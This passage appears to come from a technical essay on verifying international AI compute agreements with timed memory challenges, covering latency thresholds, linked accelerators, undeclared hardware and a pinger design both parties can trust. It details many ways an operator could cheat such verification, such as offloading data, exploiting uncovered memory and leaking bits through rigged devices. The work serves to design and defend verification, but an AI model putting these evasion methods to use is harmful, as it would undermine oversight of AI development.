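The operator can't add up the first three rows, because all of that data has to enter the accelerator through the same PCIe connection. Without NVLink, the limit is therefore about 2%, which is still 2 GB per accelerator, twice the size of the hidden model that the slow-training essay proposes to exclude from a whole group of 100. The verifier can lower the limit by also filling the host memory and unplugging the network cables, which leaves only the disks. It could also add latency pings, which don't have the same loophole because any missing piece arrives late,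 however little data is missing overall.

The table assumes a tight deadline. The memory exhaustion protocol allows twice the time an honest accelerator needs to answer, which would double every share in the table. The running time of SAGE's checksum varied by only 0.2%, so a deadline just 1% above the honest time may be possible. Network jitter hardly matters here, because allowing 100 microseconds for it gives time to transfer only another 6 megabytes over PCIe. The pinger can therefore be several switches away.

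Calculation time matters much more. The protocol's digest requires about three billion hashes to expand the seed. If an accelerator computes ten billion hashes per second, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cores, this takes about 0.3 seconds, ten times as long as reading the memory. In that time, the PCIe connection could bring in 20 GB, a fifth of the memory. A digest's calculation should therefore be light enough that reading the memory remains the slowest step.

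The 60 GB experiment in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* partly supports this type of deadline. The delay of more than 350 milliseconds for data in host memory was still clear across Google's ordinary cloud network, and even when the GPU had accessed the data shortly before the test. By the paper's formula, however, moving 60 GB at 64 GB per second should take more than 900 milliseconds. If the real delay was close to 350 milliseconds, the test probably read only part of the block. A small deletion could then go undetected, because the formula above assumes that the accelerator has to read the whole block.

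### Why linked accelerators need simultaneous challenges

If the pinger tests one accelerator in a server of eight, the other seven can help it in several ways.

The simplest way to cheat the test is to use a neighbouring accelerator's memory. Unless the neighbours' memory is also full of filler, one of them can hold a complete copy of the data and answer in the first accelerator's place. Forwarding the nonce takes microseconds, which is too short a delay to notice in a 32-millisecond test.

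The operator can also fetch missing data through neighbouring accelerators. Suppose all eight accelerators in a server are meant to be full of filler, but the operator has moved some of each one's filler to host memory. When the pinger challenges one accelerator, the other seven can fetch its missing data over their own PCIe connections and pass it on over NVLink. Eight connections deliver about 16 GB in 32 milliseconds, compared with about 2 GB for one. If the pinger always tests one accelerator at a time, each can therefore be missing 16 GB, which leaves about 130 GB across the server free for something else. If it tests all eight at once, every connection has to serve its own accelerator, and the total falls to about 16 GB.

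Finally, neighbouring accelerators could help with the computation by recomputing missing filler, or by computing part of a digest and sending back only the result. Link speed would then no longer limit the cheating. Testing all the accelerators at once leaves each with little capacity to help the others, because it has to read its own memory at full speed.

The eight challenges can start a few microseconds apart, which is enough time for a single pinger to send eight nonces one after another. An idle neighbour could send only a few megabytes over NVLink in that time, compared with 0.45 GB in a millisecond. Each accelerator also needs different data. If all eight declared the same model weights, one accelerator could read the weights once and calculate all eight answers as it goes, because modern accelerators can do a lot of arithmetic on each byte they read.

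The verifier could instead disconnect the accelerators from each other. This is easy for network cables but not for NVLink. In a typical eight-accelerator server, the NVLink connections run through the circuit board, so a technician can't unplug them. In a 72-accelerator rack, a technician would have to take the rack's switching equipment out of service. For accelerators connected by NVLink, challenging them simultaneously is more practical.

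### How many late answers should raise an alarm

Honest servers will sometimes miss even a well-chosen latency deadline. Suppose the verifier sets the deadline so that they miss it 0.1% of the time. A batch of 1,000 pings to an honest server then has one late answer on average. If the verifier raises an alarm only when more than ten answers in a batch are late, and the delays are independent, an honest server triggers a false alarm about once in 100 million batches.

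An operator that keeps 5% of the data on another server has to fetch it for about 50 of the 1,000 questions. If every fetch makes the answer late, the number of late answers is far above ten, and the operator's chance of escaping detection is less than one in 100 billion.

Smaller shares are harder to catch. The table compares two batch sizes. It assumes that every remote fetch misses the deadline.

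| Pings per batch | Alarm above | False alarms | Caught with 5% elsewhere | Caught with 1% elsewhere | Caught with 0.5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 late answers | 1 in 100 million | practically always | 54% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 30 late answers | 1 in 13 million | practically always | practically always | more than 99.9% |

A larger batch of pings detects cheating more reliably because the number of late answers from cheating grows in proportion to the number of pings, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If each ping takes ten microseconds, 10,000 pings take a tenth of a second.

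In a large data centre, a verifier that tests each of 100,000 accelerators once an hour runs 876 million batches a year. If one batch in 100 million causes a false alarm, the verifier should expect about nine false alarms a year. That is probably few enough to investigate, whereas testing every minute would produce more than 500.

An operator that knows the alarm sounds only for more than ten late answers in a batch can keep 0.5% of the data elsewhere and still pass 96% of the small batches. But it would average about six late answers per batch instead of one, which a running total over many batches would soon reveal. The verifier should therefore keep such a total as well as judging each batch separately.

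### When delays come in bursts

These odds hold only if late answers are independent of each other. But delays often have a common cause. A congested switch or a processor waking from a power-saving mode can delay many answers in a row.

Suppose 0.1% of honest answers are still late, but they come in runs of 20. One run then occurs for every 20,000 pings, so about one batch of 1,000 in twenty contains a run. Each run sets off the alarm, so the rate of false alarms rises from one in 100 million batches to about one in 20.

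The verifier could make false alarms as rare as before by raising the threshold to 80 late answers, which is enough to tolerate four runs in one batch. But the operator with 5% of its data elsewhere produces about 50 late answers, so it would almost always pass the test.

A better remedy is to change how the pinger sends its questions. It can wait for each answer before sending the next question, so that a stall makes only one answer late. If it instead sent a question every ten microseconds regardless of the answers, a single stall of 5.8 milliseconds, the longest on the Xeon E3, could make 580 answers late. Waiting doesn't help with congestion, which slows every message while it lasts, but spreading the questions out does. If the pinger sends them at random moments, averaging one per second, a disturbance of a few milliseconds will rarely affect two of them. However, 1,000 questions then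 take about 17 minutes, so cheating takes longer to detect.

Control questions, which the server can answer without reading the data under test, might also help. The pinger could send one just before or after each real question. If both answers are late, the network is the likely cause, but if only the real one is late, missing data becomes more likely. An operator could delay the control answers on purpose to excuse late real ones, so the agreement would also need to limit how often control answers may be late.

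Before agreeing on a threshold, the parties would have to record honest response times over days or weeks of normal use, including when each late answer occurred. An average late-answer rate of 0.1% is not enough, because it could result from either independent delays or runs of 20 late answers.

### The missing test between servers

When Cankaya wrote his paper, he knew of no timed network probe that could tell one server's memory from another's, and searches in early October 2026 found no later demonstration. The closest experiment is still the one with the 60 GB block, published a few months before his paper. It compared two kinds of memory in the same machine and had to detect a delay several hundred thousand times as long as the half microsecond that a well-prepared remote fetch might add.

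A direct test could start with just two servers with RDMA and a programmable network card to act as the pinger. The experimenters could move 0.5%, 1% and 5% of the data from one server to the other and count the late answers. They would have to repeat this with HBM, with a card that forwards challenges directly, and with AI software running on both machines, because Cankaya's tenfold margin is most likely to shrink under these conditions.

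## Checking the assumptions about the accelerator

A pinger doesn't rely on the accelerator's reports, but the verifier still has to know how much data the accelerator can hold, how fast it computes, and how quickly data can reach it from elsewhere. If the verifier is wrong about any of these, a correct, on-time answer may not prove anything about how the accelerator is being used.

### Upper limits instead of trust

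Built-in attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own software, works only if nobody has copied the signing key, tampered with the circuits that take the measurements, or found a flaw in the firmware. The verifier may also have to trust several manufacturers. For example, Nvidia's Confidential Computing depends on protected environments in Intel or AMD processors, according to Lenovo Press. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

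A pinger can work even if everything the chip reports is false, because a false report doesn't free up space in a full memory or shorten the distance to a remote server. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) uses the same principle to prove that a computer contains no hidden software. Its method needs no secret keys, trusted hardware or limit on the attacker's computing power, but it does need a correct specification of the system.

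Underestimating an accelerator's capabilities in the specification is more harmful than overestimating them. If the verifier overestimates its memory, an honest operator can't store all the filler and fails the first test, so both sides soon discover the mistake. If the verifier underestimates its memory, the operator has spare memory and still passes every test. The same is true of speed. The verifier should therefore look mainly for capabilities that the specification leaves out.

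### Undeclared memory

If a server can hold more data than the verifier thinks, the pinger can no longer show that all the server's memory is in use. It can still show that certain data is present, since the answers have to come from somewhere nearby.

Published figures for HBM capacity are not always precise enough. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a chip research firm, lists 180 GB for Nvidia's B200, whereas freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture* gives 192 GB. The memory stacks may physically hold 192 GB but let software use only 180 GB. In a server with eight B200s, the difference is 96 GB. The verifier would have to find out whether this extra memory exists and whether the operator could enable it.

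A whole type of memory is also easy to overlook. The list of H100 server parameters in *notes on software based compute usage verification* gives the capacity of the HBM and the disk but not of the host memory. Network cards, disk controllers, network switches and the small processors that manage a server also have memory, and samdorey leaves open how to wipe the switches.

Technicians can remove disks and network cards and test them on another machine. But HBM is sealed in the accelerator's package, so the verifier would have to X-ray samples or cut them open. If the verifier can't measure a part and the server can run without it, the simplest solution is to remove that part before the test.

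### A chip that is faster than expected

Filler only works if the operator can't recalculate it before the deadline, and whether they can depends on the speed of the chip. In the wiping experiments that samdorey describes, each piece of filler is a hash that depends on earlier hashes. An operator that deleted a piece of the filler in host memory would have to compute at least 65,536 hashes to restore it. The engineers assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which their CPU could compute about 40,900 hashes, so a processor 60% faster than expected could restore the piece just in time. The engineers also used different hash functions for host memory and HBM, each suited to the processor next to that memory, so that the CPU and the accelerator couldn't easily compute each other's hashes.

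A test of free computing capacity is just as sensitive. If an accelerator is *s* times as fast as the verifier believes, the operator can divert a share of

1 − 1/*s*

to other work and still answer on time. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips do about 3.5 times as many operations per second as the GB200 in 8-bit formats, but only 1.6 times as many in 16-bit formats. An operator that secretly installed Rubin chips could divert 71% of their capacity during an 8-bit challenge and 38% during a 16-bit one. A memory test might not reveal the swap either, because Rubin has the same HBM capacity as the GB300, the generation before it.

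Better software, like a faster chip, can let an accelerator finish a challenge early. Gligor and Woo point out that if the time limit comes from a theoretical minimum that no real program can reach, every honest machine fails, but if the limit is longer than the true minimum, the verifier can't rule out that a faster program would finish early. They conclude that the verifier needs a calculation with a proven exact minimum running time, and a program that reaches it.

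Nobody has proved a minimum time for an AI accelerator to complete a challenge. The verifier could instead estimate it by timing the challenge on its own well-cooled accelerators at their highest clock speed and paying outside programmers to find faster code. This would give a good estimate, but it wouldn't guarantee that a faster time is impossible.

### Undeclared connections

A fast connection that the verifier doesn't know about would let the operator store data outside the tested memory and fetch it in time. The pinger could not then verify where data is stored or whether any memory is free.

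The connection would have to be very fast to help the operator pass a test of the whole memory. By the earlier formula, an operator that wants to leave out 1% of the data needs a link with 1% of the speed of the accelerator's own memory. For a GB200, whose HBM delivers 8,000 GB per second, that is 80 GB per second, more than a 400-gigabit network card can carry. Inspectors should be able to find such a cable by tracing the wiring.

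Radio signals and signals on power lines are harder to find, but they carry much less data. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming can realistically limit such hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, it takes about half a second to send a 64-byte answer and three months to send 1 GB.

A well-documented connection can also cause trouble if the verifier uses figures for an older machine. In an H100 server, the PCIe connection between the CPU and an accelerator carries 64 GB per second. On the GB200, a direct link carries about 900 GB per second, according to daily.dev's summary of *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture*. An operator could therefore pass a test of the HBM while keeping up to 11% of the data in host memory on the GB200, compared with about 2% on the H100 server. To prevent this, the verifier has to fill the host memory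 at the same time.

### Altered hardware

All these checks assume that the operator's accelerators match the ones the verifier measured. If the operator has altered them, every limit may be wrong. This is a realistic concern when a state owns the data centre, and more so when the state makes its own chips.

A pinger is still harder to defeat with altered hardware than attestation is. A back door of a few altered transistors can be enough to falsify a signed statement, and may be impossible to find. An alteration that defeats a pinger has to add gigabytes of memory, a lot of computing power or a fast connection. Extra memory chips take up space and should be visible in an X-ray, although a denser chip of the same size might not be.

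Inspectors could remove a random sample of accelerators and cut them open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the parties could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres. By the sampling formula, destroying 299 accelerators gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit if 1% of all the accelerators have been altered. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, this costs about $12 million, or 0.3% of the hardware cost of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. Guards would have to be in place before the inspection is announced, so that the operator cannot replace altered units before the sample is selected.

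Cankaya's system is designed to avoid deep inspection of chips. Inspectors would check who made a device and whether its seals are intact, but he treats any chip from the other side as untrusted even after inspection. This approach may be enough for network taps, but a claim about free memory depends on what is inside the accelerator's package.

### Access, firmware and reserved memory

The challenge program also has to access the memory it tests. Ordinary programs never access physical memory directly. The operating system gives them virtual addresses and controls whether the data at those addresses is in RAM or on disk.

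Standard versions of Linux block direct access to physical memory. When the engineers in samdorey's post enabled it, the system still interrupted their program, moved its data to disk or shut it down. Running the program at the system's most privileged level solved this, but the system crashed if the program took all the memory. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with 2 GB of RAM, they eventually filled more than 1,900 MB by using a version of Linux with almost everything removed. They expect to leave less than 1 GiB unfilled on a GB200 system, though they still have to find out how much memory the accelerators' drivers need.

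If the program can't reach part of the memory, the verifier has to exempt that part, and a dishonest operator can use it. An operator might claim that its drivers need 20 GB when they need only 1 GB. The verifier can check this claim by building a minimal system on its own server, and then exempt only as much memory as that system needs.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently prevents outside devices from reading HBM directly. A pinger that depends on such reads would work only if the operator turned this protection off or Nvidia changed it.

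Malicious software could also hide in firmware, the built-in software of each component. Gligor and Woo cite cases where researchers found it in the firmware of network cards, disk controllers and USB controllers, where it can survive a restart. As with linked accelerators, the verifier must test these parts simultaneously, because an untested part could otherwise alter one that has already passed. Gligor and Woo therefore require every test to start before any test ends. The verifier could also read the firmware chips with an external device and compare the contents with a known good copy.

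### The memory in one server

A pinger might miss much of the memory and storage in a tray of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. According to SemiAnalysis, the tray has four accelerators with 186 GB of HBM each. It also has two CPUs with about 480 GB of host memory each, according to daily.dev. samdorey uses a figure of 15 TB for the disks.

The other entries in the table are rougher estimates. Disks usually contain more flash memory than advertised to replace worn cells, and the table assumes 7% extra. It also assumes two programmable network cards with 16 GB of memory each, and another 6 GB of HBM per accelerator in case freeCodeCamp's 192 GB is the physical capacity. Each accelerator's main cache holds 126 MB, and the last row includes an allowance for registers and CPU caches.

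| Where data can be stored | Capacity | Share of total | Can a pinger cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks, advertised capacity | 15,000 GB | 84% | Yes, but filling them takes about a day |
| Disks, spare flash | about 1,050 GB | 6% | No, only the disks' controllers can reach it |
| Host memory | 960 GB | 5% | Yes, except about 1 GB for the system and drivers |
| HBM | 744 GB | 4% | Yes, except a small working area |
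| Network cards | 32 GB | 0.2% | Perhaps, with a separate challenge for each card |
| HBM that may be switched off | 24 GB | 0.1% | No |
| Caches and registers | about 1 GB | less than 0.01% | Partly |

The pinger might miss about 1,100 GB in total, nearly all of it spare flash. Llama 3.3 70B, the LessWrong note's example of a permitted model, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The spare flash could hold seven models of that size. They couldn't run from there at a useful speed, but the operator could keep them there through a wipe and load them afterwards. Cankaya lists leftover flash like this as an open question.

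Removing the disks solves this problem and saves the day it takes to fill them. The remaining gap of about 58 GB per tray is too small for a 140 GB model but large enough for the same model compressed to four bits per weight, which takes up 35 GB. If the verifier also removes the network cards and confirms that the accelerators have no extra HBM, the gap shrinks to about 2 GB per tray.

If each tray left 2 GB uncovered, a rack of 18 trays would have 36 GB, just enough for the compressed model if the operator could split it among them. The slow-training essay's target of excluding a 1 GB model from a group of 100 accelerators looks unachievable, because 25 such trays would leave about 50 GB uncovered. But secretly training a large model in one rack's uncovered memory would be difficult. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so 36 GB would be enough for a model with roughly two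 billion weights, before counting intermediate results.

The disk figure also needs checking on site. Eighteen trays with these capacities hold about 300 TB, excluding the estimated entries, but samdorey puts the memory of a whole rack at 500 TB.

### TrustCheckpoints, a tested system with a proven limit

In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) applied Gligor and Woo's theory to a real device, a small computer. They aimed to show that it had returned to a known state and contained no malware. The computer first restores a saved copy of its memory, called a checkpoint. It then runs MULTIPASS, a calculation that covers everything in the tested memory, while an outside microcontroller times it.

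Suppose the memory contains *d* + 1 words, *v*₀ to *v*_*d*. The calculation treats them as coefficients of a polynomial:

*H* = Σ (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) × *x*^*i* mod *p*.

Here *x* is a random number, *p* is a prime, and ⊕ combines two words bit by bit. The numbers *s*ᵢ disguise the contents of memory, so that the device can't skip a stretch of zeros. It calculates each *s*ᵢ when needed from *k* random numbers that the verifier supplies:

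*s*ᵢ = *r*₀ + *r*₁(*i* + 1) + … + *r*_(*k*−1)(*i* + 1)^(*k*−1) mod *p*.

The device evaluates the polynomial with Horner's rule. It multiplies a running total by *x*, adds the next disguised word and repeats. This takes very little working memory.

Gligor and Woo proved that, on a detailed model of a computer, no program can reliably produce the right answer with less than

*k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles.

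The chance of an exception is at most 3/*p*. With *k* = 64, the minimum is 86 words and 2,280 cycles for each word tested. An attacker therefore can't save space or time with a cleverer program, and has to move any hidden data to slower memory outside the tested area.

MULTIPASS repeats the calculation many times in a scrambled order. If the attacker has to move *S* bytes in every pass over a connection with speed *B*, then after *P* passes the answer is late by at least

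*P* × *S* / *B*.

The verifier chooses enough passes for this delay to exceed the jitter.

### What the tests found

Doku and Dinda tested a RockPro64, a single-board computer with an ARM processor, and used a Raspberry Pi Pico W as the timer. The serial link between the two devices had several microseconds of jitter. Doku and Dinda would have preferred less than one microsecond, and compensated with 500 passes over the RockPro64's 192 KB of fast on-chip memory.

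An honest run took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. The researchers simulated an attacker that swaps one word in and out of the tested memory on every pass. This added about 4,000 microseconds to the run when the attacker used ordinary DRAM and about 1,000 when it used a faster memory region. In a single pass, the delays would have been only 8 and 2 microseconds, which the link's jitter could have hidden.

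With 50 runs of each type, all three statistical rules detected every attack. Two of the rules produced no false alarms, and the third had a 9% false alarm rate in one comparison. These error rates are hard to interpret because one of the rules with no false alarms marks the most extreme 5% of honest times as suspicious, so it should have flagged a few honest runs. The gap between the average times is stronger evidence.

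The researchers also tested the board's full 4 GB of DRAM. One pass took about 28 minutes. A 512-byte transfer to or from flash storage made the run about 3.6 seconds longer, more than 200 standard deviations. Such a transfer normally takes milliseconds, so most of the delay probably had another cause, such as starting up the storage controller. One of the two statistical tests was not significant at the usual 5% level, which suggests very few runs were done.

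The board can avoid the long test by first checking the on-chip memory, then using the verified program there to check the rest of the memory. This takes about ten seconds, but it works only if other components can't alter memory during the check.

### From a small board to an accelerator

At the speed of the 4 GB test, a single pass over an accelerator's 186 GB of HBM would take nearly a day. Dividing the work among the accelerator's thousands of cores would be faster, but it weakens the link between the calculation and the proof.

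Doku and Dinda argue that parallel hardware can't speed up MULTIPASS because every step needs the result of the previous one. This is true of Horner's rule but not of the polynomial itself. For example, a polynomial with four terms can be rewritten as

(*c*₃*x* + *c*₂)*x*² + (*c*₁*x* + *c*₀),

and two cores can calculate the two brackets at the same time. The memory order doesn't prevent this either, because in the published algorithm it depends only on the random seed. Splitting the work takes a little extra memory for the partial results. On a tiny device with every word in use, there might be no room for them, but an accelerator's registers alone have room for thousands. The proven minimum for one processor therefore says little about how quickly an accelerator could answer.

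Repeating the calculation is also less effective on an accelerator. On the test board's simple processor, moving a word out of the tested memory delays everything after it, and the delays add up over repeated passes. An accelerator can fetch data over one connection while it reads its own memory over another. If little enough data is missing, the fetch finishes before the rest of the pass and causes no delay, so the total delay is still zero after 500 passes.

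So the proof doesn't apply to accelerators, although parts of the design do. A pinger can still use calculations that cover all the data and need little working memory. Setting the deadline would require a proven limit on how fast any program can answer when memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, is the bottleneck. Doku and Dinda list functions with such a limit as future work. Until someone develops one for accelerators, the verifier has to rely on measurements and the fastest known program.

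Their assumptions about the attacker are also easier to meet on a small board that the verifier physically holds. They assume that the attacker can change any software but not the hardware, the timer or the cable, that the processor's clock speed stays fixed, and that other components that can write to memory are trustworthy or switched off. In a data centre, the operator controls all of these unless inspectors prevent it.

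### Putting the checker next to the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the subject of Petrie and Aarne's report, would reduce the need to infer what the accelerator is doing. A Guarantee Processor would monitor the accelerator's work and check it against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from tampering. In the strongest version, the processor would sit on the accelerator's data path, for example in a modified network card, and could block work that breaks the rules.

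Such a processor could count the operations in a training run or inspect the data directly, while a pinger only tests whether the hardware could answer a challenge in time. According to Petrie and Aarne, the version on the data path wouldn't require trust in the accelerator's internal operation either. Both sides would instead have to trust that the Guarantee Processor has no back door, that nobody has stolen its keys, and that nobody can open its enclosure unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne want to make the design public so that outsiders can examine it. Cankaya's doubts about jointly trusted chips apply here too.

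A pinger has no secret inside the accelerator for an operator to steal, but it depends much more than a Guarantee Processor does on the inventory being accurate. If an accelerator has 20 GB of undeclared memory, a pinger may never detect it, whereas a Guarantee Processor might still detect the data going in and out.

The most secure version of flexHEG would also take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Firmware changes would be faster to deploy, but an attacker with physical access can sometimes bypass a chip's firmware check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

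Petrie and Aarne also consider adding a Guarantee Processor to existing servers. It could replace the network card or the management controller, or use a free PCIe slot. A GB200 tray may have several free PCIe slots among its eight drive slots. In a PCIe slot, the processor would be in the same position as the closest type of pinger and would have the same difficulty confirming that the data it reads comes from HBM. Timed challenges might help with this, so the two approaches could share a device.

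## Building a device that both sides can accept

A pinger works inside the operator's building, where the operator could try to tamper with it. It also comes from a rival and sends messages to machines that hold confidential models and customer data. The design has to protect each side from the other, and no detailed pinger design that does this appears to exist. The closest model is the gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which records a cluster's traffic with the outside without requiring either side to trust the other's chips. Much of that design also applies to a pinger, but a pinger can't delay messages by a few milliseconds as a gateway can.

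### The parts of a pinger

The requirements in the table assume batches of 10,000 questions, one every ten microseconds, with answers of 64 bytes.

| Part | Task | Rough requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of nonces | Supplies an unpredictable number for each question | One secret seed per batch |
| Clock | Times each answer | Steps of a few nanoseconds |
| Send-and-receive path | Puts questions on the cable and takes answers off it | The same delay every time |
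| Hash unit | Condenses the batch into a commitment | About 50 megabits per second |
| Store | Keeps the batch until the commitment is ready | About 1 MB |
| Reporting channel | Carries commitments and alarms to the verifier | One short message per batch |

This takes little computing power. The gateway's designers would use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. They calculate that one hashing circuit handles about 34 gigabits per second and takes up roughly 1% of an FPGA that costs $4,000 or less. A pinger needs less than one six-hundredth of that speed.

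The send-and-receive path is the hardest part to get right, because any variation in its delay adds to the jitter. It helps to finish all other work before sending the challenge. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025) describes an identity check that also depends on very fast answers. In that system, servers generate the challenges in advance and load them onto FPGAs, which send them as plain Ethernet frames. Doku and Dinda similarly used a separate circuit board to draw the random numbers for their timer.

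### Fixed logic and its price

Cankaya wants the taps inside the operator's facility to contain as little logic as possible, and no software. A tap would read only the parts of a message needed to route it, and would hash the rest without interpreting it. This leaves an attacker very little to exploit, and experts can check the whole circuit. He cites TrustGuard as a precedent for such small devices. TrustGuard is a research project whose prototype checks everything an untrusted processor sends out, with a circuit description only 3,543 lines long.

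An FPGA offers some protection against back doors, because its manufacturer can't know which circuit the buyer will load. But anyone who can reach the chip's programming connection after installation could load a different circuit.

A tap this simple is less flexible. It can't detect where one file ends and the next begins, so the verifier has to demand long stretches of traffic or rely on the operator's list of what each stretch contains. Cankaya accepts this limitation because the auditing room can run any program, so the parties could apply a better test invented next year to this year's records.

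This argument is weaker for a pinger. A tap captures everything that passes, whereas a pinger records only the responses to the challenges it sent, and software written later can't add challenges to that record. A new type of accelerator may also need a new deadline or a different challenge. The parties could fix the circuit but leave a few numbers adjustable, such as the deadline and the batch size, and have inspectors from both sides change them on site.

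### What each side fears

The verifier mainly fears that the operator will predict the nonces, slow the clock or forge the reports. The operator can't cheat just by switching the pinger off, because the verifier would notice the missing reports. The operator would have to make the device produce plausible false output that passes later checks, as Cankaya points out for taps.

The operator fears that the pinger will carry out model weights or customer data. What the pinger receives depends on the challenge. If the server hashes each block with the nonce, the pinger receives only hashes. If the pinger reads memory directly through the network card, it receives the data itself. At 10,000 reads of 64 bytes an hour, it would take about 25 years to collect a 140 GB model, even if it could transmit everything it read. But a single read is large enough to hold an encryption key. The operator can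 reduce this risk by opening only chosen regions of the server's memory to the pinger, which RDMA allows.

The operator also has to worry that a rigged pinger could send messages that exploit a flaw in a server's network card, or send commands to malicious software already hidden in the server.

### How the gateway settles similar fears

The gateway handles messages as follows.

1. The operator and the verifier each supply a device that generates random numbers. Both devices commit to a number by sending its hash, then reveal the number, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. Cryptographers call this a coin-flip protocol. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's.
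2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that the sender could choose freely, using the joint random numbers where the values have to be unpredictable. These parts could otherwise carry hidden signals. For example, a customer who chooses between two port numbers sends one bit per connection, which adds up to about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second.
3. It collects the messages and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no information.
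4. A hash unit that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of messages and sends out only the hashes.
5. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the hash unit sends. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them.
6. The operator's equipment receives the hashes as light, turns them into electrical signals and sends them out again as fresh light at times of its own choosing. This removes any message hidden in the timing or in the properties of the light. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's hash unit, which checks that the operator changed nothing.

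The splitters are the parts that both sides have to accept. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can check it under a microscope, and it has no logic in which anyone could hide a back door.

Some hidden channels remain. With a schedule based on 10-millisecond windows, the operator could still encode up to 19 bits in the number of messages per window, and potentially far more in their order, unless the gateway fixes both. The largest remaining channel is the AI output. A model's answers can vary slightly without failing a check, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an operator with 200,000 GPUs could use this variation to send out about 40 megabits per second. At that rate, the operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A pinger's reports don't have this channel because they contain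 no AI output.

### Random numbers that stay secret until the question

The gateway's coin flip needs a small change to work for a pinger. Both sides learn the gateway's random numbers before it uses them, so without the change an operator would know a pinger's questions in advance.

1. The pinger draws a secret seed and sends the operator its hash.
2. The operator replies with a random number of its own.
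3. The pinger hashes the seed, the operator's number and the number of the question together. The result is the nonce for that question.
4. After the batch, the pinger reveals the seed. The operator checks it against the hash from step 1 and recalculates all 10,000 nonces.

The operator can't predict the questions without the seed, and the verifier can't influence them because the pinger fixed the seed before it received the operator's number. The operator needs this limit on the verifier because encrypted data looks like random numbers. If the pinger could choose its nonces freely, it could pass off stolen data as nonces in its reports or send disguised commands into the servers.

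A rigged pinger could still calculate the nonces, then fake a fault if they don't suit whoever rigged it. Each faked fault can leak about one bit. Cankaya discusses the same trick for the auditing room and proposes that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

A public source of randomness is another option. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for supervising banks, derives its nonces from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular times, so the bank can't predict them and the supervisor can't choose them. The design also fixes the times in advance, since a supervisor that controlled the timing could wait for a number that suited it. A beacon could determine which servers a pinger tests on a given day. It is less suitable for generating the questions themselves, because the operator can also read the beacon and could work out every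 question the pinger will ask until the next number appears.

### A fast path for questions and a slow one for reports

The gateway protects the operator by delaying messages, but such delays would ruin a pinger's measurements. A well-prepared fetch from another server might take half a microsecond, and holding an answer for 10 milliseconds adds almost 20,000 times that.

Even equipment that normally passes messages on immediately is a problem if the operator controls it, because the operator could use it to add a short delay to honest answers, then drop the delay to hide the time the server takes to fetch missing data. The verifier could detect this by putting a splitter on each side of the equipment and timing it separately, but leaving such equipment off the challenge cable is simpler.

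Reports have no such deadline, so the signal cleaning should be done on the reporting channel. The operator can hold reports for seconds or even minutes before forwarding them, and the pinger can issue one fixed-length report every hour, regardless of what happened.

| Gateway feature | Use between pinger and server | Use between pinger and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Yes, they add only a tiny constant delay | Yes |
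| Joint random numbers | Yes, but secret until the question goes out | Yes, to protect the commitment |
| Overwriting free parts of messages | Unnecessary if the format is fixed | Unnecessary if the format is fixed |
| Holding and re-sending | No | Yes |

The questions can follow a fixed format because they are all alike. If the cable leads to only one server, the pinger can use plain Ethernet frames without port numbers or other fields to choose. Only the nonce changes, and the operator can check it after the batch.

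Unlike a tap, a pinger sends messages into the operator's network. The operator's splitter records each one, but a harmful message will have reached the server before the operator finds it. The operator should therefore also set the server's network card to ignore any message that isn't in the agreed format.

### Clocks and response times

Cankaya's taps send no timestamps, because a rigged tap could hide a message in the last few digits of a precise time, which nobody else can confirm. Both sides instead record when each hash reaches them. A pinger can't do the same, because its evidence is the response time itself, which the verifier can't reconstruct from a report that arrives seconds later.

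The pinger could report only how many answers in the batch were late. A number between 0 and 10,000 can carry up to 14 bits, so hourly reports carry at most 336 bits a day. That is too little to leak a model but enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The operator can time the same answers through its splitter and dispute a false count, so the pinger could get away with miscounting only answers very close to the deadline. An hourly pass or fail would carry only 24 bits a day, but the verifier couldn't tell from it whether the late answers came in a burst.

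It seems best to send out only a pass or fail result with a commitment to the full list of times, and to keep the list inside the facility. The list can then be examined in the auditing room when something looks wrong.

A commitment can also leak a little information. A rigged pinger could keep changing the last digits of the times until the hash starts with the bits it was built to leak. Leaking 20 bits this way takes about a million attempts. The operator can prevent this with another random number. The pinger hands over the complete record, the operator adds its number, and only then does the pinger calculate the hash. The operator also calculates the hash and checks that the two match.

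The operator might heat the pinger or disturb its power supply to slow its clock. This gains very little when a challenge requests a single piece of data, because a clock that runs 1% slow understates a response time of 1.5 microseconds by only 15 nanoseconds. A slow clock matters more in a test of the whole memory, where a 1% error could use up the entire safety margin.

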